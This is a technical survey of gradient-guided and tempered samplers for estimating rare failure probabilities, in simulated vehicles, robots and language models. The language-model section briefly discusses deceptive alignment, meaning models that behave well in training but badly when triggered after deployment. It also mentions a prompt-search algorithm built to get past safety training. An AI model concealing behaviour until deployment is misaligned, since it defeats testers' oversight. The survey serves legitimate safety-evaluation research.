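In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer applied NUTS, an off-the-shelf Hamiltonian sampler, to three simulated systems. They smoothed the target with a Gaussian in the distance to failure, which replaces the penalty βr with r²/(2v), and used v between 0.01 and 0.1. NUTS chooses the number of steps by stopping when the path begins to turn back. The Gaussian penalty is very weak near the boundary. In the two-corner problem, v = 0.01 would make about 41% of the samples failures, and v = 0.1 only about 4%.

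They compared the sampler with plain Monte Carlo and with particle Gibbs, a gradient-free Markov chain method that here ran 1,000 simulations in parallel to build each sample.

- A neural network balances an inverted pendulum while random torques push it, and fails if the pendulum leans more than 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. Each disturbance has 50 torques, one for every tenth of a second.
- A car approaches a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The disturbances are errors in the car's sensors and changes in the pedestrian's acceleration, and any collision is a failure.
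- A lunar lander has noisy readings of its altitude, horizontal speed and rate of rotation. It fails if it lands at more than 6 metres per second, a different criterion from the lander that misses its pad.

| System | Samples | Hamiltonian | Particle Gibbs | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 10,000 | 98% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| Car and pedestrian | 20,000 | 78% | 17% | 0.05% |
| Lunar lander | 30,000 | 16% | 0.024% | 0.003% |

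The percentages are the shares of samples that failed. The Hamiltonian runs took much longer than plain Monte Carlo: for the lander, 375 minutes compared with 13. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer report 5 to 10 times as many failures per unit of time. Their failure rates and running times imply a larger gain over plain Monte Carlo, about 30 times for the pendulum and more than 100 times for the other two. The gain in independent failures is smaller because a chain's states are correlated.

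In the driving scenario, the baselines found only collisions caused by sensor noise. The Hamiltonian chains also found collisions in which the pedestrian changed course, including some where the car had already stopped and the pedestrian walked into it. Engineers may not want to count those against the car. In the lander's most likely failure, the readings were slightly too low at first, then too high when it should have increased thrust.

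The need for gradients also changed which controller was tested on the lander. The original controller was a lookup table, which has no useful derivatives, so Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer trained a neural network to imitate it. They found failures of the network, and the table may fail in other ways.

It is less clear whether the samples followed the failure distribution. Failures from plain Monte Carlo follow it exactly. For the pendulum, there were about 30 of these, with an average log-likelihood of −18.4. The Hamiltonian failures averaged −24.7, so they were typically about 500 times less likely. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, since the log-likelihoods of the 30 Monte Carlo failures varied by only about 3.

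A better explanation for the difference in average log-likelihood is that the Hamiltonian and plain Monte Carlo samples contain the failure modes in different proportions. Hamiltonian failures averaged −17.4 when the pendulum fell in the negative direction and −28.1 when it fell in the positive direction. Their overall average of −24.7 means that about two thirds fell in the positive direction. If the same two averages apply to the plain Monte Carlo failures, only about a tenth of those did. The ten chains started from different disturbances, and a chain that starts in a rare mode and stays there gives that mode too much weight. The published table has at least one error, a maximum log-likelihood below the mean in the driving scenario, so the comparison needs checking against the data.

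### Robots with constraints, 2024, and later work

Robot tests often have constraints that a gradient step can break. Parashar, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based Bayesian Inference for Testing of Autonomous Systems*, looked for obstacle positions that would make a vehicle crash on a racetrack. An obstacle off the track is no use as a test, and the track has no simple formula, so they trained a neural network to classify points as on or off the track. After every Langevin step, the sampler uses the network's gradient to move any stray obstacle back onto the track.

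Parashar and colleagues also looked for reference paths that a robot would struggle to follow. They generated paths by feeding sums of sine waves into a simple vehicle model, because changing the points of a path independently would produce jagged paths that no vehicle could drive. They then trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses data, to describe each control signal with a few numbers, and the sampler searches over those numbers.

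Their chain carries momentum from one step to the next, which should help it move through shallow dips. According to theory they cite, the number of steps this version needs grows, under certain assumptions, with the square root of the number of coordinates rather than linearly. In simulations and hardware experiments, the method used half as many samples as a random walk and found up to twice as many failures.

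That result is about finding failures, not sampling them in proportion to their probability. The published algorithm has no accept-or-reject step, so it doesn't correct errors from finite steps, and moving obstacles back onto the track changes the distribution further. The tester also chooses the distribution of obstacles or paths to suit the test, so it may not match how often they occur in operation. *RADIUM* (2024) uses gradients and a similar exponential target to predict failures of complete robot systems and then repair them.

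Some later work on driving trains neural networks to generate failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains one to generate observation errors that cause collisions. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied Adaptive Stress Testing and DiFS, the diffusion-based sampler of Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, to a commercial driving planner. Plain Monte Carlo found no failures in more than 2,000 simulated episodes, while Adaptive Stress Testing and DiFS each found some in 300. Those 300 episodes cannot include all of DiFS's training, which began with 500 random trajectories and then sampled another 500. Finding no failures in 2,000 random episodes shows only that failures probably occur in fewer than about one in 700.

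### Parallel tempering

*Parallel tempering* helps a chain move between failure modes by running several chains at once, each with its own β. The chain with the lowest β moves freely because its target is close to the disturbance model, while the chain with the highest β collects failures. The sampler occasionally proposes swapping the states of two neighbouring chains.

The combined target for all the chains is the product of their separate targets. Suppose a chain with β₁ is at x₁ and a chain with β₂ is at x₂, with shortfalls r₁ and r₂. (The subscripts here number the chains, not the coordinates.) The acceptance ratio for a swap is

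q_β₁(x₂) · q_β₂(x₁) / (q_β₁(x₁) · q_β₂(x₂))

Both p(x₁) and p(x₂) appear once above and once below the line, as do Z(β₁) and Z(β₂), so they all cancel. Only the penalties remain, and the rule is

α = min(1, exp((β₁ − β₂)(r₁ − r₂)))

If the chain with the higher β has the larger shortfall, the sampler always swaps. If instead a chain with β = 5 has a shortfall of 0.5 and a chain with β = 10 is at a failure, the sampler swaps with probability exp(−(10 − 5) × 0.5), or about 8%. The simulator has already computed both shortfalls, so a swap needs no new runs.

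In the two-corner problem, a state can cross from right to left while β is 2, then move up the ladder and become a failure in the left-hand corner. If that corner contains 15% of the failures, then in the long run 15% of the failing states in the chain with the highest β will be there. This method requires the tester to simulate every chain on the ladder. The values of β must also be close enough together, because chains with very different shortfalls hardly ever swap.

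### Why failures alone do not reveal P_F

Every sample from p_F is a failure, whether P_F is one in a hundred or one in a billion, so counting failures gives no information about P_F. In principle, the tester could still recover P_F from the samples, because the definition of p_F gives P_F = p(x)/p_F(x) for any failing x. The tester knows p(x), but would have to estimate p_F(x) from how dense the samples are near x.

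This is feasible in two dimensions. Consider a square with sides of 0.1 whose lower left corner is at (3, 3). Every point in it is a failure, and the disturbance model gives the square a probability of 1.46 × 10⁻⁷. About 4% of samples from p_F land there, and dividing the square's probability by that fraction gives a failure probability of 3.64 × 10⁻⁶. But in a problem with 400 coordinates, no two samples would ever land in the same box of this size. The remedies below connect p_F to a distribution whose normalising constant is known.

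### Bridge sampling between neighbouring targets

For a ladder 0 = β₀ < β₁ < … < β_K, let Z_k = Z(β_k). Since Z₀ = 1, the product of the ratios Z_k/Z_{k−1} is Z_K, much as the product of the threshold probabilities in subset simulation is P_F. The penalty does not apply to failures, so P_F/Z_K is the share of samples from the last target that fail. Multiplying Z_K by this share gives the estimate of P_F. In the two-corner problem with a final β of 10, the estimate is 9.42 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.387 = 3.64 × 10⁻⁶.

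*Bridge sampling* estimates each ratio from samples on both sides. Write w_k(x) = p(x) exp(−β_k r(x)) for the target before normalising. Averaging √(w_k/w_{k−1}) over samples from target k−1 gives

∫ (w_{k−1}/Z_{k−1}) · √(w_k/w_{k−1}) dx = (1/Z_{k−1}) ∫ √(w_{k−1} · w_k) dx

Averaging √(w_{k−1}/w_k) over samples from target k gives the same integral divided by Z_k. When we divide the first average by the second, the integral cancels and Z_k/Z_{k−1} remains. With δ = β_k − β_{k−1}, the estimate is

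Z_k/Z_{k−1} ≈ (average of exp(−δr/2) over target k−1) / (average of exp(δr/2) over target k)

In the two-corner problem, the averages for the step from β = 5 to β = 10 are 0.268 and 1.67. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.161, which matches the ratio of the two entries in the first table.

The accuracy depends on how much the neighbouring targets overlap, measured by G = ∫ √(q_{k−1}(x) · q_k(x)) dx, which is one if the targets are identical and zero if they don't overlap. With N independent samples from each target, the squared relative error is about 2(1/G² − 1)/N. Between β = 5 and β = 10, G is 0.67, so a thousand samples from each target give a relative error of 5%. If we go straight from β = 0 to β = 10, G is only 0.02, and the same number of samples would give an error above 200%.

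### Neural bridge sampling, 2020

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) combines smoothed targets, gradients and bridge sampling. The method starts with N disturbances drawn from p and repeats these steps.

1. Raise β until the predicted ratio Z_k/Z_{k−1} falls to a chosen value.
2. Resample the population, giving each disturbance a weight of exp(−δr), so that those closer to failure tend to survive.
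3. Move every member with several Hamiltonian steps.
4. Estimate the ratio by bridge sampling.

The method stops when a chosen share of the population fails. If each ratio is 0.1, the two-corner problem takes five or six stages, about as many as subset simulation.

The "neural" part increases the overlap between neighbouring targets. After each stage, the method trains a normalising flow network to transform the current population into something close to a standard Gaussian, a step Sinha and colleagues call *warping*. If both neighbouring targets become nearly Gaussian, they overlap well, and an invertible change of variables does not alter their normalising constants. The Hamiltonian steps also work better in the new variables, because long, thin regions of high probability become rounder.

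They tested the method on six problems with 50,000 to 100,000 simulator evaluations each. The table shows their results, averaged over ten trials, as typical relative errors. For the two racing problems, the figures include random variation but not bias, because the reference values were uncertain.

| Problem | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Adaptive multilevel splitting | Bridge sampling | Bridge sampling with warping |
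|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two corners | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| Mountain car | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing driver A | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing driver B | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

The full method did best on every problem, but the gradients do not seem to be the main reason. Bridge sampling without warping also uses gradients, and it did worse than gradient-free splitting on two of the six problems. Warping made a more consistent difference. With only ten trials, small gaps such as 11% against 10% mean little. A run and its gradient also count as one evaluation, which favours the gradient-based methods if gradients take extra time.

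In the mountain car problem, a neural network controller drives an underpowered car up a hill. Earlier researchers had formally verified that the controller succeeds from every starting position in a certain range, provided the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the controller failed about once in 60,000 runs. The failure region was so irregular that splitting and unwarped bridge sampling did worse than plain Monte Carlo.

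The rockets must land within 15 metres of the centre of a pad while wind gusts, described by 100 numbers, push them off course. Sinha and colleagues tested whether each design's failure rate was above 1 in 100,000 landings. Plain Monte Carlo could determine this for Rocket 2 but not for the safer Rocket 1, while neural bridge sampling showed that both rates were above the threshold.

The racing drivers are two neural networks with almost the same average score, 903 and 899. A failure is a score below 150 on a randomly generated track, and driver A fails about two and a half times as often as driver B. The simulator renders images and provides no gradients, so Sinha and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, as a surrogate. The reference estimate for driver B came from two million plain runs, which would contain about 19 failures and leave an uncertainty of over 20%.

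### Path sampling along β

Path sampling takes the ladder to its limit and lets β rise continuously. Differentiating Z(β) = ∫ p(x) exp(−βr(x)) dx with respect to β brings down a factor of −r(x):

dZ/dβ = −∫ r(x) p(x) exp(−βr(x)) dx

Dividing by Z(β) turns the integral into an average over the smoothed target:

d ln Z/dβ = −(average shortfall under q_β)

Integrating from zero to a final value β* gives ln Z(β*), and adding the logarithm of the share of failures at β* gives ln P_F. The tester therefore only needs to record the average shortfall, shown in the last column of the first table, at a range of β values.

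The spacing of the β values affects the accuracy of the estimate. Suppose a tester measures the average shortfall perfectly at β = 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and joins the points with straight lines. The area under the lines is 12.28 instead of the true 11.57. This error carries into the logarithm of the estimate, so the estimate of P_F is 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, half the correct value. Adding more values of β between 5 and 10 would reduce the error, but running longer chains would not, because the measured averages are already exact.

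In their path sampling, Lipkis and Agogino choose the sharpness of each chain's target at random instead of from a fixed grid, which turns the integral into an average over chains. Sinha and colleagues prefer bridge sampling because path sampling is hard to combine with choosing β as the method runs.

### Inverse importance sampling

A ladder of targets requires samples from every rung. Eshra, Papakonstantinou and Nikbakht (2024), in *A direct importance sampling-based framework for rare event uncertainty quantification*, use only one smoothed target and find its normalising constant afterwards. Their method is called ASTPA, short for Approximate Sampling Target with Post-processing Adjustment. It relies on the identity

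P_F = C · (average of 1[ρ(x) ≤ 0] · p(x)/h(x) over samples from the target)

where h(x) is the smoothed target before normalising and C is its total. The chain's samples provide the average. To estimate C, the tester then does the following.

1. Fit a simple distribution Q, usually a mixture of Gaussians, to the chain's samples.
2. Draw new, independent samples from Q and run the simulator on them.
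3. Average h(x)/Q(x) over the new samples. The result estimates C, because ∫ (h/Q) · Q dx = ∫ h dx.

The chain finds the failures first, so the tester only has to choose a Q that resembles that sample, rather than guess Q in advance.

Eshra and colleagues smooth the target with a logistic curve, which gives a weight of 0.1 at the failure boundary and rises towards one inside the failure region. They also measured the effect of incorrect smoothing on a problem with two correlated variables and a failure probability of 2.51 × 10⁻⁷, using about 4,000 runs in each of 100 repetitions.

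| Smoothing | Error of the average | Error of C | Error of the estimate | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too loose | 40% | 13% | 40% | 2.38 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Recommended | 3% | 2% | 3% | 2.52 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Too tight | 0% | 13% | 13% | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ |

Few samples fail when the smoothing is loose, so the average is unreliable. With tight smoothing, nearly every sample fails, but the chain explores the target poorly and Q fits it badly. The estimates from tight smoothing are also 7% too low on average, several times more than chance would explain over 100 repetitions. One possible cause is that, to guard against outliers, the method computes C from each half of the new samples and takes the smaller value if they differ by more than a factor of three.

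Plain Monte Carlo would need more than four billion runs to match the 3% error achieved with the recommended smoothing. This case is favourable because it has only two variables and exact gradients that count as part of each run. In problems with up to 500 variables, Eshra and colleagues fit a single Gaussian with independent coordinates. They suggest roughly 5,000 to 10,000 runs for high-dimensional problems with failure probabilities below 10⁻⁴.

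Those runs go further because each Hamiltonian proposal takes only one step. To make that step effective, the sampler estimates the target's shape during burn-in and scales its moves to match. An optimiser chooses the starting point by finding a peak of the smoothed target. In the two-corner problem, it would find one corner and the chain would stay there. Q would then cover only that corner, and the estimate would be half of P_F, as it is for importance sampling centred on one corner.

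The 2025 gradient-free version reduces this risk. Eshra and Papakonstantinou replace the Hamiltonian steps with the Crank–Nicolson move, which here accepts a candidate according to the ratio of the two logistic weights. They pick starting points from their preliminary search, favouring failures where the smoothed target is high. If the search finds both corners, Q covers both, and the estimate of P_F can be accurate even when no chain crosses between them, because the independent draws from Q measure how much each corner contributes. The chains' samples can still represent the corners in the wrong proportions, so a tester would have to reweight them to use them as test cases.

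## Rare outputs of language models

A language model's input is text, so a chain used to find its failures must move between sequences of tokens (word fragments). Wu and Hilton (2024), at the Alignment Research Center, built such a chain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* to estimate failure probabilities too small for plain Monte Carlo to measure. They compared it with other methods on problems whose answers they had already found by brute force.

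### A benchmark with known answers

The systems under test are three small transformers with one, two and four layers. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most language models. Each model reads a sequence of tokens and gives each of the 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary a score called a *logit*. It then outputs the token with the highest logit, so the same input always produces the same output. The disturbance x is the input, and a failure is any input that makes the model output a chosen target token t. The targets are ordinary tokens that stand in for outputs a developer would want to prevent.

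Wu and Hilton drew inputs of 21 to 34 tokens from eight distributions, including English words, Spanish tokens and fragments of Python code. The tokens at different positions are independent, so p(x) is the product p₁(x₁) · … · p_k(x_k). One distribution, called "icl" for in-context learning, produces prompts that contain text such as "A for American R for Return C for crack" and end with a letter and the word "for". A model that follows the pattern completes the prompt with the word paired with that letter earlier.

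For each model and distribution, they ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and counted how often the model output each token. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs. With that many runs, plain Monte Carlo has a 6% chance of producing a one-in-a-million output at least once. The measured probabilities are uncertain for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu point out that a probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to only about four hits in 2³² runs, a relative error of about 48%.

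### Changing one token at a time

The chain's target distribution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T)

where M_t(x) is the logit of the target token and T is a temperature that the tester chooses. This is a smoothed target, with the logit in place of the shortfall and 1/T in place of β. Unlike the smoothed targets of the previous section, q keeps rising inside the failure region, so it favours inputs that produce t by a wide margin. A tester who wants the failing inputs as test cases, in the proportions of p_F, has to reweight each one by exp(−M_t(x)/T).

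At each step, the sampler does the following.

1. Pick a position i in the sequence at random.
2. Compute the gradient of M_t with respect to the token at that position. This gives every token v in the vocabulary a number d_v, a linear estimate of how much v would contribute to the target's logit.
3. Draw a replacement token with probability proportional to p_i(v) · exp(d_v/T).
4. Run the model on the new sequence x′ and accept it with probability min(1, r), where

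r = (p_i(x_i′)/p_i(x_i)) · exp((M_t(x′) − M_t(x))/T) · (g(x|x′)/g(x′|x))

Only one token changes, so the other factors of p cancel. Computing the last ratio requires a second gradient at x′, as with a Langevin step. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for prompts that get past a model's safety training.

Suppose a position can hold only two tokens, A and B, which are equally likely under p, and T = 1. The chain is at A, where the gradient predicts that B would raise the logit by 2, so it proposes B with probability 0.88. In the model run, the logit rises by only 1. If the gradient at B correctly predicts a drop of 1 for going back, the chain would propose A from there with probability 0.27. The ratio r is then e × 0.27/0.88, or about 0.83, so the chain usually accepts the move to B, and the occasional rejections correct for the gradient's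 overestimate.

The method makes approximate Gibbs updates and corrects for the approximation with an acceptance step. The updates would be exact if the logit were linear in the choice of token. Approximating avoids the thousands of model runs that an exact update could take.

### From the chain to a probability

Most of the chain's states may be failures even if failures are extremely rare under p, so the estimate has to undo the tilt towards high logits. Importance sampling gives each state the weight p(x)/q(x), which equals Z · exp(−M_t(x)/T), where Z is the normalising constant of q. The same samples also provide Z, because the average of exp(−M_t(x)/T) over q is 1/Z. Writing w_j for exp(−M_t(x_j)/T), the estimate is

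P_F ≈ (sum of w_j over the states that output t) / (sum of w_j over all states)

The final line of the printed pseudocode inverts the weight, but the formula in the appendix text matches the one above. At T = 1, a failing state with a logit of 20 has 3 × 10⁻⁷ times the weight of a safe state with a logit of 5. A chain can therefore spend half its time at failures and still return a tiny probability.

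The temperature matters because both sums must be accurate. Suppose the target's logit is Gaussian under p and the model outputs t when the logit is at least 4.75 standard deviations above average, which happens about once in a million inputs. At a temperature low enough for half the chain's states to fail, half of the denominator comes from inputs with below-average logits, but the chain visits such inputs only about once in a million steps. At a temperature 2.4 times as high, only 0.3% of the states fail, but 65,536 independent samples would give an estimate accurate to about 8%.

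Wu and Hilton tried nine temperatures between 0.2 and 5 for each model and distribution, and kept the one that worked best on 100 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. These tokens are more common than the ones in the test, and Wu and Hilton expect that tuning on rarer tokens would help moderately. They also report that the method of estimating Z made little practical difference.

For each target, 32 chains ran in parallel, each with 1,024 discarded burn-in steps followed by 2,048 recorded steps. This made 32,768 burn-in steps and 65,536 recorded steps in total, so the chains used 50% more runs than the other methods.

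### Scoring the estimates

The *Itakura–Saito loss* is u − ln u − 1, where u is the true probability divided by the estimate. It is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low, so it penalises underestimating a risk more than overestimating it. When the samplers find no failure, they return an estimate of zero, which has an infinite loss.

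Wu and Hilton adjusted every estimate e to a · e^c + b before scoring it, where b makes zero estimates slightly positive and so avoids infinite losses. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss for each method and input distribution, each time leaving out the token they were about to score. Fitting these constants requires the true probabilities of similar tokens, which a tester would not have for a real rare failure.

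They compared the chain with three methods and a constant guess. *Independent-token importance sampling* also uses gradients, but it tilts the token distribution at each position separately, so it cannot favour particular combinations of tokens. Its draws are independent and need no burn-in. *Quadratic logit decomposition* and *Gaussian logit difference* estimate the probability from the model's internal numbers without looking for a failing input. The table gives average losses over the eight distributions, followed by the losses of the 4-layer model on two of them.

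| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | "icl", 4 layers | "spanish", 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 2.50 | 2.64 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 2.19 | 2.50 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 2.39 | 1.77 |
| Independent-token importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 2.30 | 1.66 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 0.55 | 2.19 |

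Wu and Hilton attribute the chain's advantage on the largest model to interactions between tokens. Larger models are harder to approximate as linear functions, and a method that treats positions separately misses outputs that depend on a combination of tokens. The "icl" results fit this explanation, since a word early in the prompt matters only if its letter also appears at the end. But on "spanish", the chain did worse than both independent-token sampling and quadratic logit decomposition. The chain beat independent-token sampling on five of the eight distributions with the 4-layer model and lost on five of the eight with the 1-layer model, so the evidence for a trend with size comes from only a few cases.

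Even the best estimates were rough. Wu and Hilton also scored the methods by squared error in the logarithm of the probability. By that measure, the chain's typical error on the 4-layer model was a factor of about 5, compared with a factor of 14 for guessing the same probability every time.

### Failures that no search can find

The chain can give a positive estimate only if it finds at least one input that produces t. Wu and Hilton regard this as a basic weakness of importance sampling, because it makes estimation at least as hard as finding an adversarial input. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. This cryptographic function turns any input into 256 bits with no visible pattern, and there is no known practical way to find an input that produces a given output. A chain would have no near misses to guide it and would return zero. But the probability of a particular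 output can be estimated by treating the bits as random, which gives 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

One reason to study rare outputs is *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that a model behaves well in training and badly when it detects that it has been deployed. A tester could define an input distribution that gives some probability to every input the model might receive, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output. If the cue that triggers the bad behaviour is hard to find, a sampler will miss it.

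Their alternative, *activation extrapolation*, fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and estimates how much of the distribution's tail would produce t. Quadratic logit decomposition does this with the activations just before the output.

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations.
2. Split each activation into a part a, along one direction that matters for the target token, and a remainder b. Choose the split so that a and b are uncorrelated.
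3. Combine every a with every b, which makes n² artificial activations.
4. Report the fraction of these that would make the model output t.

Recombining the a and b parts of 65,536 inputs gives 4.3 billion combinations. If a and b are independent and contribute equally to the output, an event with probability 10⁻⁸ needs only about 10,000 inputs instead of 100 million. If the output depends on a alone, recombining gains nothing. Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, which limits the method's accuracy. When Wu and Hilton used many more inputs, the method improved but levelled off below the two importance samplers.

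The hash function shows that estimating a probability can be much easier than finding an example, but extrapolation from samples may still miss a hidden trigger. If the part of the model that responds to the trigger is inactive on every sampled input, the recorded activations may contain no information about that part. An alternative is to calculate from the network's weights instead of from samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), also co-written by Hilton, does this for simple networks with random, untrained weights. Parulekar and Liu note that its algorithms can outperform Monte Carlo even on rare events, but the theory does not yet cover trained language models.

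Extrapolation also produces no test cases, because it never identifies a failing input. Wu and Hilton see a possible use for it in training, where developers could adjust a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. Doing this with importance sampling amounts to ordinary adversarial training on the failing inputs the sampler finds, but extrapolation could in principle reduce failures that no search has found.

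Two features of the benchmark limit how far the results apply to real failures. Its prompts consist of independently sampled tokens and do not resemble natural text, so the probabilities do not describe what users would encounter. It also considers only a single output token, which a developer could filter out, whereas harmful behaviour usually involves many tokens or a series of actions. Wu and Hilton suggest that a second language model could judge longer outputs, for example by deciding whether code contains a bug, but they did not test this.

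### Removing the fit

The ranking of the methods depends partly on the adjustment before scoring. Parulekar and Liu tested the same methods on the same benchmark without this adjustment, using a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Both importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros and became the main competitor to their own splitting method, though its overestimates were most severe for the rarest tokens.

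In tuning experiments for the splitting method, random-walk steps typically gave about twice the loss of Langevin steps, even with twice as many proposals. Some estimates for hexadecimal inputs were far too low, mainly because the fitted distribution of activations had the wrong tails, not because the chains moved slowly. Some of the sampled activations may not correspond to any input text.

### When the output is random

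Wu and Hilton's models always give the same response to a given input. Deployed models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce thousands of harmless responses and then a harmful one. For a fixed prompt, the disturbance x is the response, and p(x) is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to the response's tokens.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, ran Metropolis–Hastings chains over whole responses. Their target is proportional to p(x) · exp(λf(x)), where f(x) is a score and λ controls how strongly the chain favours high scores. To propose a new response, the sampler cuts the current one at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. The probability of the beginning cancels in the acceptance ratio because both responses share it. The probabilities of the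 two endings cancel because the model also generates the proposals. The acceptance probability is therefore

α = min(1, exp(λ(f(x′) − f(x))))

This move needs no gradients or token probabilities. But changing an early token means rewriting everything after it, which can remove whatever made the response rare. For longer texts, Dorman and colleagues suggest proposals that rewrite only the middle.

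They tested the method on TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The score was a readability index, so a rare failure was a story that is very hard to read. They increased λ in stages and combined samples from all stages to estimate probabilities. The chains generated as many tokens as 4.2 million ordinary completions but reached events orders of magnitude rarer than those completions did. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of the rarest estimates by almost 100%, so those estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

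The samples were also useful as test cases. Many of the least readable stories repeated a fragment such as "ru" dozens of times, and the model gave this text a surprisingly high probability. A developer could stop such outputs early by counting repeated tokens, which takes little computation.

### Splitting and reweighting responses

Language models generate text one token at a time, so a sampler can split a run as in the left-turn example and concentrate on promising beginnings. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) uses this approach to generate text that meets given constraints. Sequential Monte Carlo extends many partial texts at once, weights them by how well they fit the constraints so far, and repeatedly replaces poor ones with copies of better ones.

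Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a related method to estimate failure probabilities.

1. Start N responses to the same prompt, each with weight 1/N, and let the model extend them by a few tokens.
2. Group the partial responses by how likely they seem to end in failure.
3. Copy or drop responses at random within each group until all groups have about the same size, then share each group's total weight equally among its members.
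4. Repeat until the responses are complete, and add up the weights of those that fail.

The estimate is unbiased however the tester groups the responses, but poor groups increase its variance. A classifier that detects harmful text has little text to classify after a few tokens, so Liu and colleagues first group responses by the model's activations and switch to the classifier later.

Liu and colleagues ran each method 40 times, with 14,336 samples per run, on one toxic-story problem with a failure probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The estimates from the most efficient version of their method had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵. Plain Monte Carlo would have a standard deviation of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ with the same number of samples, so their method needs about half as many for the same precision. *Twisted sequential Monte Carlo*, which learns to predict which partial texts will lead to failure,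 did worse than plain sampling, with a standard deviation of 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues emphasise that the average of their 40 estimates was within a few per cent of the reference value, but that value is itself uncertain by 28% because it is based on about 13 failures.

The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the classifier's threshold to include milder toxicity, then reused their weighted samples to estimate the new failure probability. Most versions of the method came within about 2% of the new reference value. Reused samples from twisted sequential Monte Carlo underestimated the probability by 61%, because they were concentrated on the original failures. A chain that targets p_F has the same problem, since it never visits disturbances outside the original definition of failure.

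In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead use importance sampling. They draw responses from an altered version of the model that produces harmful answers more often. On models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, this method matched plain Monte Carlo estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They checked most estimates against 10,000 plain samples per query. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, that many samples would contain only about one failure, so estimates for rarer failures were not checked precisely.

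Their plain sampling results also show why one answer per request is a weak test. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they always chose the most likely token. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama produced at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. Rewording a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is of little use in predicting the probability for another.

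### Do the samples follow the failure distribution?

A good probability estimate does not guarantee representative test cases. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested the samples directly in *PosteriorBench*. They generated a billion responses from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and labelled them for simple behaviours such as swearing or switching to Chinese. The responses that showed a behaviour are exact samples from its failure distribution. They used these samples to make 21 tasks with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹.

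Each sampler was judged by how far its failures were from the exact distribution, counting both the likely failures it missed and the unlikely ones it produced. None of the methods was both efficient and accurate. Giving the model a special instruction took little computation, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Training the model on real failures kept improving the samples and caught up after about a million runs, but this method first has to find those failures by plain sampling. In one example, true failures were typically about 20 times less likely under the trained sampler than under the exact distribution, and about 80 billion times less likely under the instructed model.

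Xun and colleagues did not test a Metropolis–Hastings chain. Their rules make one hard to use, because every sampler must calculate the probability of any response under its own distribution and may use at most two model runs per response. The benchmark also excludes methods that need a graded score, because it reports only whether a response fails. Many real failures have no obvious graded score.

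### Models in current use

Forecasting requires less access to a model than gradient-guided sampling does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts with the probability of a given behaviour for each of a limited set of prompts. It fits the upper tail of these probabilities and extrapolates to the much larger number of prompts that a model will receive after release. The method could predict how often prompts would exceed a danger level that none of the test prompts had reached. Fitting a log-normal distribution instead led to severe underestimates. According to Dorman and colleagues, the experiments included Claude 3 and 3.5, which were production models at the time but have since been replaced. The forecasts estimate how often failures will occur but do not supply samples of them.

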